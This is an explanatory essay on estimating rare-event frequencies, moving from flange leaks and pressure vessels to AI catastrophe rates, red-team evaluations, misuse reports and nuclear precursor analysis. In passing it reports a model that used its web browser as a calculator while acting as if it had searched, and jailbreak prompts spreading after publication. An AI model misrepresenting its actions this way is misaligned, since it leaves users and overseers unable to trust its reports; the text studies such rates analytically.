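Here μ is the frequency multiplied by the exposure. If μ is 2, there is a 14% chance of no events, a 27% chance of exactly two and a 5% chance of five or more. The formula assumes that events are independent and that the frequency is constant, which is reasonable for flanges on different platforms over a few years.

An analyst has to work backwards from the count to the frequency. Exact 95% confidence limits give the range of μ compatible with the observed count. If μ were at the lower limit, a count this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were at the upper limit, so would a count this low or lower. Dividing both limits by the exposure gives the limits for the frequency.

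| Events counted | Lower limit for μ | Upper limit for μ | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 11.7 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 10.7 | 28.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 | 1.5 |

Bain's 18 small-flange leaks in 1.82 million flange-years give confidence limits of 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ leaks per flange-year. For large flanges, two leaks in about 167,000 flange-years give wider limits of 0.15 × 10⁻⁵ and 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. All three competing estimates for large flanges fall within that range, so the two recent leaks can't show which method was best.

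The same arithmetic can rule out chance as an explanation. If the steam vessels in the old surveys had burst at the COVO study's frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year, the probability of seven or more failures would have been about one in 50 billion. Even for the two failures left after the nuclear screening, the probability would have been only 0.5%.

### When nothing has happened

If no event has occurred, dividing the count by the exposure gives a frequency of zero, which is rarely believable. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning, in 1983, that zero events do not mean zero risk. The usual remedy is to find the highest frequency that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing. For a frequency λ and an exposure E, the chance of no events is e^(−λE), so:

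e^(−λE) = 0.05

λ = 3.0 ÷ E

This is often called the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, and the true frequency could be anywhere below it. The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, so under the two-sided convention in the table above, the 3.0 would be 3.7.

O'Donnell and colleagues applied this method to LPG storage vessels. They searched ten incident databases, which held perhaps 20,000 separate events, for a vessel that had suddenly broken apart in normal operation because of a manufacturing defect. Four candidates survived the first screening, but all seemed to involve corrosion, excessive pressure or both, or a different kind of vessel. That left no failures in 3.36 million vessel-years for large vessels:

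3.0 ÷ 3,360,000 = 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ failures per vessel per year

This is just below the Purple Book's 10⁻⁶. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest a frequency of about 10⁻⁷ for large vessels, but the clean record alone cannot establish that. The chance of seeing no failures would be 71% at 10⁻⁷ and still 36% at 3 × 10⁻⁷. They also used a computer model of how cracks grow in steel, which gave 10⁻⁷ or less for the three vessels they studied. The model is useful because it does not depend on the incident databases, but it does depend on assumptions about how many defects the welds contain, which the team took from thick-walled vessels examined by the nuclear industry.

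The limit also depends on which vessels count as relevant. If only a third of the experience is relevant, the exposure falls to 1.12 million vessel-years and the limit triples to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor could easily exclude about that much, for example by trusting only the figures for western and central Europe, which give 1.2 million vessel-years and a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Using only the North American vessels would raise the limit to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶.

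One misclassified incident would also change the estimate. O'Donnell and colleagues could not conclusively reject one of their four candidate failures, so they repeated the calculation with one failure. The best estimate for large vessels became 3 × 10⁻⁷, with two-sided limits of 8 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. They also admitted that an early failure, perhaps in the United States in the 1940s, could be missing from the databases. An analyst can allow for missing reports by multiplying the exposure by the probability that a failure was recorded. If that probability is 50%, the zero-event limit doubles.

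### Twenty company-years without a catastrophe

Suppose the companies that build the most advanced AI models have together operated for 20 company-years without a particular kind of catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people. The upper limit on the rate of such catastrophes is 3.0 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a year for each company. At that upper limit, five such companies would together average one catastrophe about every 16 months.

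| True frequency per company-year | Chance of a clean record over 20 company-years |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 98% |

The clean record should surprise neither someone who expects a catastrophe every 20 company-years nor someone who expects one every 1,000. It is only 2.7 times as likely under the second rate as under the first. The five companies would need a clean record of 60 years to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

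Safety tests have the same limitation. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, and asks how strongly this favours a low rate of harm over one twice as high. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is strong evidence. If they are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. For rates around one in 100,000, the result provides almost no evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

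Better tests can provide more evidence from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by that team then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, while it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% to do the same. This calculation requires knowing the team's two success rates, and for catastrophic behaviour there are few known unsafe models to test the team on.

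### A billion conversations

Common failures are much easier to measure, because a popular chatbot has billions of conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about 100 times in a billion, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 20%. A smaller sample can miss it completely. A million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such failure, and an analyst would need 30 million for a 95% chance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million conversations, notes that its own method can miss rare failures when the sample is too small.

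Estimating a failure rate from a billion conversations also requires an accurate automatic checker. If the conversations contain 100 real failures and the checker wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms. The estimated rate could then be a thousand times too high, even with a tiny statistical error.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. If a failure occurs only in the 1% of conversations about a certain subject, checking a million of those is as informative as checking 100 million at random. This saves effort, but it depends on knowing which conversations are riskiest.

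Developers also worry about kinds of failure they have never thought of. The Good–Turing estimate, an old method that biologists use for undiscovered species, gives the approximate chance that the next trial will reveal a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred once in 10,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about 0.12%.

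Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary confidence limit, a developer who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will stop too early more than the stated 5% of the time. Li and colleagues also show that nobody can promise in advance that a fixed number of tests will be enough, because the unseen failures could be spread over so many rare types that testing hardly reduces the chance of meeting a new one.

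### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian methods combine the count with what the analyst believed beforehand. For a failure frequency, the usual starting point is a gamma distribution, whose two parameters behave like an imaginary earlier record of a events in b units of exposure. After k real events in an exposure of E, the new average estimate, or posterior mean, is:

posterior mean = (a + k) ÷ (b + E)

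The table shows two analysts who start from different priors and see the same data. The last row shows a hypothetical future with far more evidence.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 events in 50 company-years | 0.5 events in 5 company-years |
| Prior mean | 0.01 a year | 0.1 a year |
| After 20 company-years with no events | 0.007 a year | 0.02 a year |
| After 2,000 company-years with 40 events | 0.0198 a year | 0.0202 a year |

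The priors no longer matter with 2,000 company-years of data, but with 20 the estimates differ almost threefold, although both analysts calculated correctly. A more confident pessimist, with a prior of five events in 50 company-years, would also start at 0.1 events per company-year but end at 0.07, ten times the optimist's figure. Anyone reporting such an estimate should therefore always state the prior and how much weight it carries.

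Srivastava and Sah suggest taking the prior from the base rate in the relevant field, such as medical imaging or algorithmic trading, and refining it as incidents accumulate. This is sensible where a base rate exists. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, the prior has to come from expert judgement, and the posterior will mostly reflect that judgement.

Choosing the weight of a prior is difficult even with good industrial data. Suppose a plant has had one leak in 20,000 flange-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times Bain's rate. If the analyst uses all of Bain's 18 leaks in 1.82 million flange-years as the prior, the posterior mean is 1.03 × 10⁻⁵, so the plant's own leak barely changes the estimate. But this plant may be unlike the average platform. A weaker prior of one leak in 100,000 flange-years has about the same mean but gives an estimate of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The right weight depends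 on how much plants differ.

### Pooling similar plants or models

A hierarchical model estimates how much failure frequencies differ between plants. It treats each plant's frequency as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the distribution's width from all the plants' data together. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) applies this approach to ship compartments, which often have too little data on coating failures to be fitted separately.

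Here is an invented example with five AI models, each of which has had a million conversations.

| Model | Failures | Each model separately (per million) | All models identical (per million) | Hierarchical (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The five counts average 2. If the models were identical, chance alone would give the counts a variance of about 2, but their actual variance is 4. The analyst attributes the other 2 to real differences between the models. A gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 is equivalent to a prior of two failures in one million conversations, so the estimate for model A is (2 + 0) ÷ (1 + 1) = 1.0 per million. Each estimate moves halfway towards the average. With ten million conversations per model and the same prior, each would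 move only about a tenth of the way.

This usually gives better estimates than either extreme, but only if nobody could have said beforehand which member of the group would be the worst. A chatbot and an agent that can delete files do not meet that condition. If model E is the first that can act on its own, pulling its estimate down towards those of four harmless predecessors is a dangerous mistake. Five models are also too few to measure the variation between them well.

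Analysts can test whether pooling is justified. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft for the US offshore regulator, includes a check on whether data sources are similar enough to pool and a hierarchical model for sources that vary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that compared novices using a language model with novices using only the internet on five tasks. The researchers modelled the tasks both separately and hierarchically, and chose a hierarchical model because it best predicted data left out of the fit. This test works well when there are enough results to leave some out, but a record of rare catastrophes has too few.

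### Models replaced within months

All these calculations assume that past exposure is relevant to the system in use now. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits on what AI agents can do, and warns that these limits depend on assumptions that audits do not test and can change substantially with them.

The first assumption to fail for AI is that the frequency is constant. If five developers each replace their model every four months, the models now in service have at most 1.7 company-years of experience combined. Using only that experience raises the upper limit on the frequency of catastrophes from 0.15 to 1.8 per company-year, which is too high to be useful.

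The standard solution is to keep the older evidence but give it less weight. If each generation of models counts half as much as the next, the effective exposure can never exceed twice that of the current generation, however long the record continues without an event. The limit in this example would be about 0.9 per company-year. Choosing the weight is another judgement, like Bain's decision to use ten years of leaks.

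For common failures, a developer can instead test the new model on old conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the result. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. The worst forecast was for the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

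The replay method was about as accurate overall as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. It did better for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it did better for 8. The assumption's accuracy is mildly encouraging for pooling successive models, because it means that many rates did not change much. But these models were closely related and had similar abilities. The replay method also needs a huge supply of recent private conversations. Using a public collection from 2023–24 instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

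### Copies with the same fault

Flanges on different platforms mostly leak for separate reasons, but every copy of an AI model has the same faults. One bad update can therefore cause thousands of failures in a day, and counting them as independent events makes the estimated failure rate look far more precise than it is.

Suppose a company records 100 failures from four faulty updates, each of which caused 25. If it treats the failures as independent, the 95% confidence limits on the expected number of failures are 81 and 122. If it treats them as four events, the limits are 1.1 and 10.2 faulty updates, or 27 and 256 failures. The standard solution is to count the underlying faults or use a model that allows for extra variation between clusters. Either way, the company would need about 25 times as many failures to get the precision that independent failures would give, and somebody would have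 to investigate each failure to find out which ones share a cause.

Engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. Cross and Youngblood cover common-cause failures in their guide, in which one cause disables several components at once. If two pumps each fail independently one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures come from a shared cause, both fail about one time in 1,000. A company that uses one copy of an AI model to check another should expect the copies to share much more than a tenth of their failures.

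Clustering also affects records with no incidents. A million harmless conversations with one model are good evidence about that model under similar conditions, but they are only one trial of whether the developer's training methods reliably produce safe models. Srivastava and Sah describe how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment reactivated old code. Counting every bad order would give a large sample, but they all came from one fault. The millions of orders the firm had handled correctly before that day gave little evidence about the risk of the next deployment.

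### Users who adapt

The rate of harm also depends on what people use an AI system for. Suppose a system causes 5 failures per million chats and 50 per million tasks in which it acts as an agent. If agent tasks grow from 10% to 40% of use, the overall rate rises from 9.5 to 23 per million, although neither kind of use has become more dangerous.

Analysts can correct for this by calculating a separate rate for each kind of use and weighting the rates by the current mix of uses. Li and colleagues' method has a similar extension for cases where the test tasks differ from real use in a known way. Separate rates require many more events, however. Ten events might be enough for one rough overall rate, but dividing the data by five user groups and 12 months creates 60 categories. At ten events each, those categories need 600 events, and each also needs its own exposure figure.

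Ordinary use may change slowly enough for this to work. In the OpenAI study, changes in users' conversations between two releases would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold if the test set-up had matched the live product perfectly. But the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments, so the study can't show how much was due to users.

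Failure rates are harder to predict when people attack the model deliberately. Once somebody publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it, and a failure that was rare last month may be common this month. Reweighting old data cannot predict this increase, because the prompt was not in the old data. The best available remedy is to pay skilled people to attack the model before release and to keep measuring afterwards, which gives earlier warning but no dependable forecast of the rate.

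### A few enormous losses

The Poisson distribution describes how many events occur, not how severe they are. For many kinds of accident, an average severity is good enough. But losses may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme events account for much of the total loss.

For example, suppose the smallest loss an analyst counts is $1 million and losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. The average loss then depends on the largest possible loss.

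| Largest possible loss | Average loss per event |
|---|---|
| $100 million | $4.7 million |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million |
| $1 trillion | $13.8 million |

The average doubles between the last two rows, but 100 recorded events would usually not be enough to tell which row is correct. Even if losses of up to $1 trillion are possible, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 exceeds $1 billion. An insurer who priced policies from that record would probably charge too little, but would appear prudent and profitable until the first very large claim.

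The standard fix is extreme value theory, which fits a curve to only the largest losses and extends it beyond them, so most of the data go unused. If the curve is fitted to the worst 5% of events, 1,000 events supply only 50, and even 50 leave the steepness of the curve uncertain by about 14% (one standard error). The method is also reliable only if unprecedented losses follow the same pattern as the largest recorded ones, which is doubtful if a new ability makes a new kind of accident possible. For accidents that have never happened, engineers more often work from precursors, which are observed events that are steps toward a worse accident.

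## What reports of AI misuse can and cannot measure

AI developers regularly publish reports on how criminals, spies and propagandists misuse their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that used the company's Claude models. OpenAI publishes collections of cases, such as *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and shorter reports on one or two cases. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers one of the latest reports. Google monitors its Gemini models in a similar way, and Mengesha and colleagues summarise its reports.

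| Source | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, threat report | Selected operations in seven areas, from hacking to scams | December 2025 to August 2026 |
| Anthropic, study of hackers | 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity | March 2025 to March 2026 |
| OpenAI, collection | Eight case studies, mostly scams and covert influence operations | Published February 2026 |
| OpenAI, short report | Two influence operations | Published October 2026 |
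| Google, several reports | New kinds of misuse, such as malware with a language model built in | 2025 and 2026 |

None of these counts has a denominator, such as the number of accounts the company checked. The closest available figure is a ratio from 2025. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, OpenAI said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them, and cited millions of scam-detection interactions a month. If the ratio applies to interactions, people used ChatGPT for scams at least several hundred thousand times a month, whereas OpenAI's February collection describes three scam operations.

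The companies don't present their cases as a representative sample. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts are only some of those it banned, and it picked them because it had enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques.

The unit being counted also varies. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy the model behind ChatGPT. That is one operation, but in a count of accounts it would outweigh thousands of lone scammers. Counting victims would give a third total. In one case in Anthropic's report, a criminal broke into a single software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

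### Counts follow detection

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. A company that hires more investigators or finds another partner will therefore probably report more misuse.

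Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a chatbot in one year and the company detects 5% of them, or 50. The next year it detects 100. The table shows three hypothetical explanations for the increase.

| What changed | Attempts | Share detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection doubled | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Attempts doubled | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Detection quadrupled and attempts halved | 500 | 20% | 100 |

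A rise in the total number of reported cases of AI misuse doesn't, by itself, show whether actual misuse doubled, stayed level or halved. A fall would be equally ambiguous, since attackers may have become better at hiding.

A company could estimate its detection rate by having its staff open accounts and pose as attackers. If it caught 40 of 200 such accounts, the rate would be 20% for attackers who behave like the staff. Real attackers who have learned to avoid a ban would be harder to catch.

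Without a denominator, an absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well explain why the report has no hacking cases involving these models, but the models may also have had fewer users or cost attackers more.

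### Attackers respond to defences

Attackers change their behaviour in response to defences, which industrial parts such as flanges don't do. One Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware if they did. A detection rate measured in January may therefore be wrong by March, even if the company has changed nothing.

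OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it was increasingly finding groups that appeared to use several AI models. One was a repeat offender, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other companies' models. Each company sees only part of such an operation. If two companies report it, adding their totals counts it twice.

The company may not see other misuse, or may record it under the wrong name. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and nobody monitors it when a criminal runs it on a private computer. In Anthropic's report, criminals stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That activity would at first have looked like the victim's own in the service's records.

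If a developer introduces a safeguard and 600 of its 1,000 attackers switch to an open-weight model that works equally well for them, the developer's count of attackers falls by 60% but the harm stays the same. The safeguard may still have been worthwhile, since some of those attackers might have given up if no substitute had existed, but the count doesn't measure how many would have.

Risk calculations are also more complicated for AI misuse because the number of attempted attacks may depend on their chance of success, whereas a blast wall doesn't affect how often gas leaks. If a safeguard cuts that chance from 10% to 1% and attackers respond by automating ten times as many attempts, the expected number of successes is unchanged.

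### Three attempts to find a trend

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on three kinds of deliberate harm. The method assumes that risk builds up through recorded use, but attackers don't declare their attempts, and failed attacks go unreported.

The first case concerned data breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees after AI-enabled attacks. The team compared the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. AIID had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second, while AIM had three and four. The team therefore turned to the telecoms company Verizon's annual breach reports, which combine records from investigators, police, insurers and others.

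| Breaches in finance and insurance | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations | 117 | 50 |
| Organisations of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| All organisations | 927 | 1,300 |

Recorded breaches at large organisations fell by more than half, while those in the whole sector rose by 40%. The fall may not be real, because some breaches were recorded without the organisation's size. If large organisations accounted for more than about 27% of these in both years, their total rose. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in who supplied Verizon with data.

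Verizon's data also can't show how often attacks succeed. In the first year, 87% of the recorded incidents at large organisations were confirmed breaches, compared with 28% across the sector. Large organisations probably deal with most failed attacks internally, so Verizon never receives reports of them. The team could estimate that there were 1,500 to 2,500 such organisations in the world, but not how many attacks they faced, and it didn't classify the harm or the exposure.

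The second case was investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, so the number involving deepfakes could be about 14 times as high.

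Most victims also never complain. The US Federal Trade Commission estimates, from surveys from 2005 to 2017, that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Using that figure, Mengesha and colleagues calculated that the 62,000 complaints might represent about 1.24 million victims. The surveys predate deepfake scams, so the calculation supports little more than the conclusion that the true number of victims is probably much larger than 62,000.

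To measure exposure, Mengesha and colleagues needed the number of scam attempts. Security companies had reported increases ranging from fourfold to 14-fold, but these covered different kinds of deepfake and different periods. The figures also depend on what the companies detect, and they are no closer to a count of scam attempts than the software-popularity index that Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes in general. Mengesha and colleagues thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, but were too unsure to classify the trend.

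A falling success rate per scam message could mean that people are learning to recognise the scams. But the rate could also fall without anyone becoming harder to fool. If AI makes scam messages almost free, criminals can send far more of them to people who were never likely to respond.

The third case was voice-clone fraud, in which a scammer imitates a real person's voice. Mengesha and colleagues could classify it only by using the whole population at risk as the denominator, instead of the people scammers had targeted. They call this denominator weak because the population hardly changes from year to year, so the rate follows the number of victims.

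Suppose the number of scam victims doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 in a country of 250 million adults, while scam calls increase fivefold. The rate per adult doubles, but the rate per call falls by 60%. The whole population is the right denominator for a household that wants to know its chance of losing money in a year. The rate per call is better for judging whether people or banks are resisting the scams more effectively. Mengesha and colleagues therefore seem too strict in arguing that only the targeted population is relevant to the harm of interest.

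### Attributing a crime to AI

Police, fraud and breach statistics cover far more cases than the companies' reports, and they include crimes committed with any company's model. Their main weakness is that they rarely record whether the criminal used AI. A victim usually can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote an email. Mengesha and colleagues found no source that sorted financial-sector breaches by how much they involved AI.

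They got around this by assuming that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI. This is reasonable under their definition, which counts any use of AI in support of an attack. But it makes "AI-enabled breach" mean almost the same as "breach", so the count can't measure how many breaches happened because of AI.

A count of AI-enabled crimes can also rise only because criminals adopt the same software as everyone else. If there are 50,000 scams every year and the share involving AI grows from 10% to 60%, the number of AI-enabled scams grows from 5,000 to 30,000, although people are no more likely to be scammed. Verizon judges that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up known techniques. Total losses can be measured without deciding which crimes involved AI, and they are closer to what the public cares about. But they also change with the economy, policing and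 banks' security, so they can't isolate the effect of AI.

### What the reports are good for

The reports can prove that a kind of misuse exists. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed what Mengesha and colleagues call the first documented large-scale cyberattack with minimal human intervention. One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that nobody can or will carry out such an attack. But outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account, because the evidence is in its private records.

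Reports of misuse can also provide lower bounds. Reuters reports OpenAI's finding that a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month (Sophia, 2026). If that is correct, scams that use ChatGPT have at least hundreds of victims a month. The true figure could be ten or a thousand times higher, but the lower bound may already justify some precautions.

The mix of methods is more informative, although selection can distort it. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware. With that many accounts, chance would move the figure by only about three percentage points. But if accounts that wrote malware were twice as likely as other malicious accounts to enter the sample, the true share would be about 51%. Anthropic also found that AI directly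 carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its September report, but it chose those cases for their novelty, so they don't show that most AI-assisted hacking now works this way.

Misuse records could also supply some of the conditional probabilities in a risk assessment, such as the chance that an intruder who gets into a network goes on to steal data. Published case studies are poorly suited to this because they mostly leave out failures. A developer's full records would be better, since they include accounts whose attempts failed. Even these would miss cases where the attacker went on to succeed with another tool. The number of attempts would still have to come from another source, which is one reason models of AI-assisted cybercrime rely on experts' estimates.

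### How insurers price crime

Insurers sell policies against burglary and hacking, even though burglars adapt to locks and hackers adapt to firewalls. This is good evidence that rates are possible for adaptive threats. An insurer divides the claims it paid by the number of policies, so it doesn't need to know how many burglaries were attempted, and it can change the price when a policy is renewed. Victims have a strong reason to report their losses because they want the money. A bank's insurer can also price the risk of a breach without knowing whether the attacker used AI.

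Insurers have much less data on AI failures and misuse. Trout and colleagues explain that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention the risk nor charge for it. An insurer that pays a claim under such a policy may have no reason to record what the AI did. Cyber insurers have a shared incident database, and US securities rules require companies to disclose serious cyber incidents. Trout and colleagues recommend equivalents of both for AI.

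They also expect AI to change too fast for insurers to set prices from past claims, and propose using scores from safety and performance tests instead. Tests can at least cover the current system, but a score only shows that one system is more reliable than another. An insurer needs some record of losses to know how much less to charge for the more reliable one.

Cyber insurers can also spread their risk across many customers, as long as those customers don't all suffer losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

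Even complete insurance records would leave out some of the misuse in the companies' reports. Someone who reads covert propaganda, or a dissident whom a government tracks with AI, usually has no loss to claim for.

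## Estimating rare severe events from near misses

Insurance claims can't give a frequency for an accident that has never happened. For such accidents, engineers count precursors, or steps towards the accident, and estimate how likely each kind was to go further:

severe-event rate = sum over precursor types of (precursor rate × conditional probability of escalation)

For example, if a country's nuclear plants lose grid power ten times a year, and one such loss in 5,000 damages a reactor core, this precursor contributes 0.002 accidents a year. A record with no accidents would give only an upper limit on the accident rate, but ten power losses a year are enough to estimate how often they occur. The conditional probability that a power loss damages a core is harder to estimate, because no one has observed 5,000 power losses.

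### The nuclear programme

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the programme began shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, on the advice of a committee that had reviewed the first major study of reactor risk. Plant operators were already legally required to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant. Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute", so the reporting probability is close to one.

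NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. A contractor screens 100 to 200 reports a year and keeps those that meet set criteria, such as a loss of grid power or a failed safety system. About 85% drop out.
2. An analyst takes a computer model of the plant concerned, which contains the combinations of failures that would damage the core. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed and usually leaves everything else at its normal probability.
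3. The model gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage.

Suppose a plant loses grid power while one of its two backup generators is broken. Both things have already happened, so each gets a probability of 1. If the other generator fails 2% of the time, and operators then fail to restore power in time in 10% of cases, the conditional probability of core damage is:

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

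If the generator is broken but the grid stays up, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. With 0.03 grid losses a year and a generator out of order for 94 days, the increase is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. These probabilities are invented, and a real model has far more branches, but the increase still depends on how long the fault lasted, so the analyst must know its duration as well as the fact that it occurred.

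An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶. If the result is at least 10⁻³, the event is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress.

| Event | Probability of core damage | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| South Texas 1, July 2024: loss of grid power | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Precursor |
| Waterford, March 2024: transformer fire and reactor shutdown | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | Not a precursor |
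| Catawba 2, 1996: loss of grid power, with one generator unable to supply power for over two hours | 2 × 10⁻³ | Significant |
| Davis-Besse, 2002: damaged reactor vessel head and other faults | 6 × 10⁻³ | Significant |
| Davis-Besse, 1985: loss of the main water supply, and an operator error that cut off the backup | 10⁻² | Significant |

The Waterford fire scored higher than the South Texas event but did not count as a precursor. For events that shut down a reactor, the NRC raises the threshold to the plant's own figure for a lasting loss of normal cooling, which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ at Waterford. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on a threshold that differs from plant to plant.

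*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) identifies nine precursors from 165 reports from 2024. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the operator had issued no report. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the others, so a year with one severe precursor can carry much more risk than a year with ten ordinary ones.

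### Criticism of the estimates

For the programme's first report, which covered 1969 to 1979, analysts examined 19,400 reports from operators, found 169 precursors, and estimated that severe core damage occurred 1.7 to 4.5 times per 1,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry's safety institute replied that the estimate was 30 times too high.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983), an internal NRC memo, describes the dispute. Some of the industry's objections were reasonable, because the accident models did not match the plants' actual equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. But the industry also added the years of operation up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which automatically lowers the estimate.

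Minogue considered the core damage frequency the programme's least reliable result. The analysts could observe how often trouble started, but every later step in the sequence relied more on calculation. They derived the failure probability of one backup cooling system from only eight events. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, describe another weak step. For failures found in routine tests, the analysts subjectively estimated the chance of repair at 90% if operators could easily fix the fault from the control room and 50% if someone had to go to the equipment. Changing 90% to 99% would make an unrepaired failure ten times less likely.

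Basin and colleagues worked for the company that had done much of the original analysis, yet they advised against treating the result as an absolute frequency. They considered it a rough indicator of the industry's past performance and noted that the study gave no uncertainty range.

Adding up the conditional probabilities also biases the estimate upwards. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares this sum with three other estimators, using precursors from 1990 to 1993. Such a bias can arise from double counting. Suppose an accident requires a grid loss while the generator is broken. Grid losses happen 0.1 times a year, and the generator is broken 2% of the time, so we would expect two accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. Scoring the 100 grid losses at 0.02 each gives two, and scoring the 20 years of broken generators at 0.1 a year also gives two. An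 analyst who adds both kinds of precursor gets four accidents instead of two.

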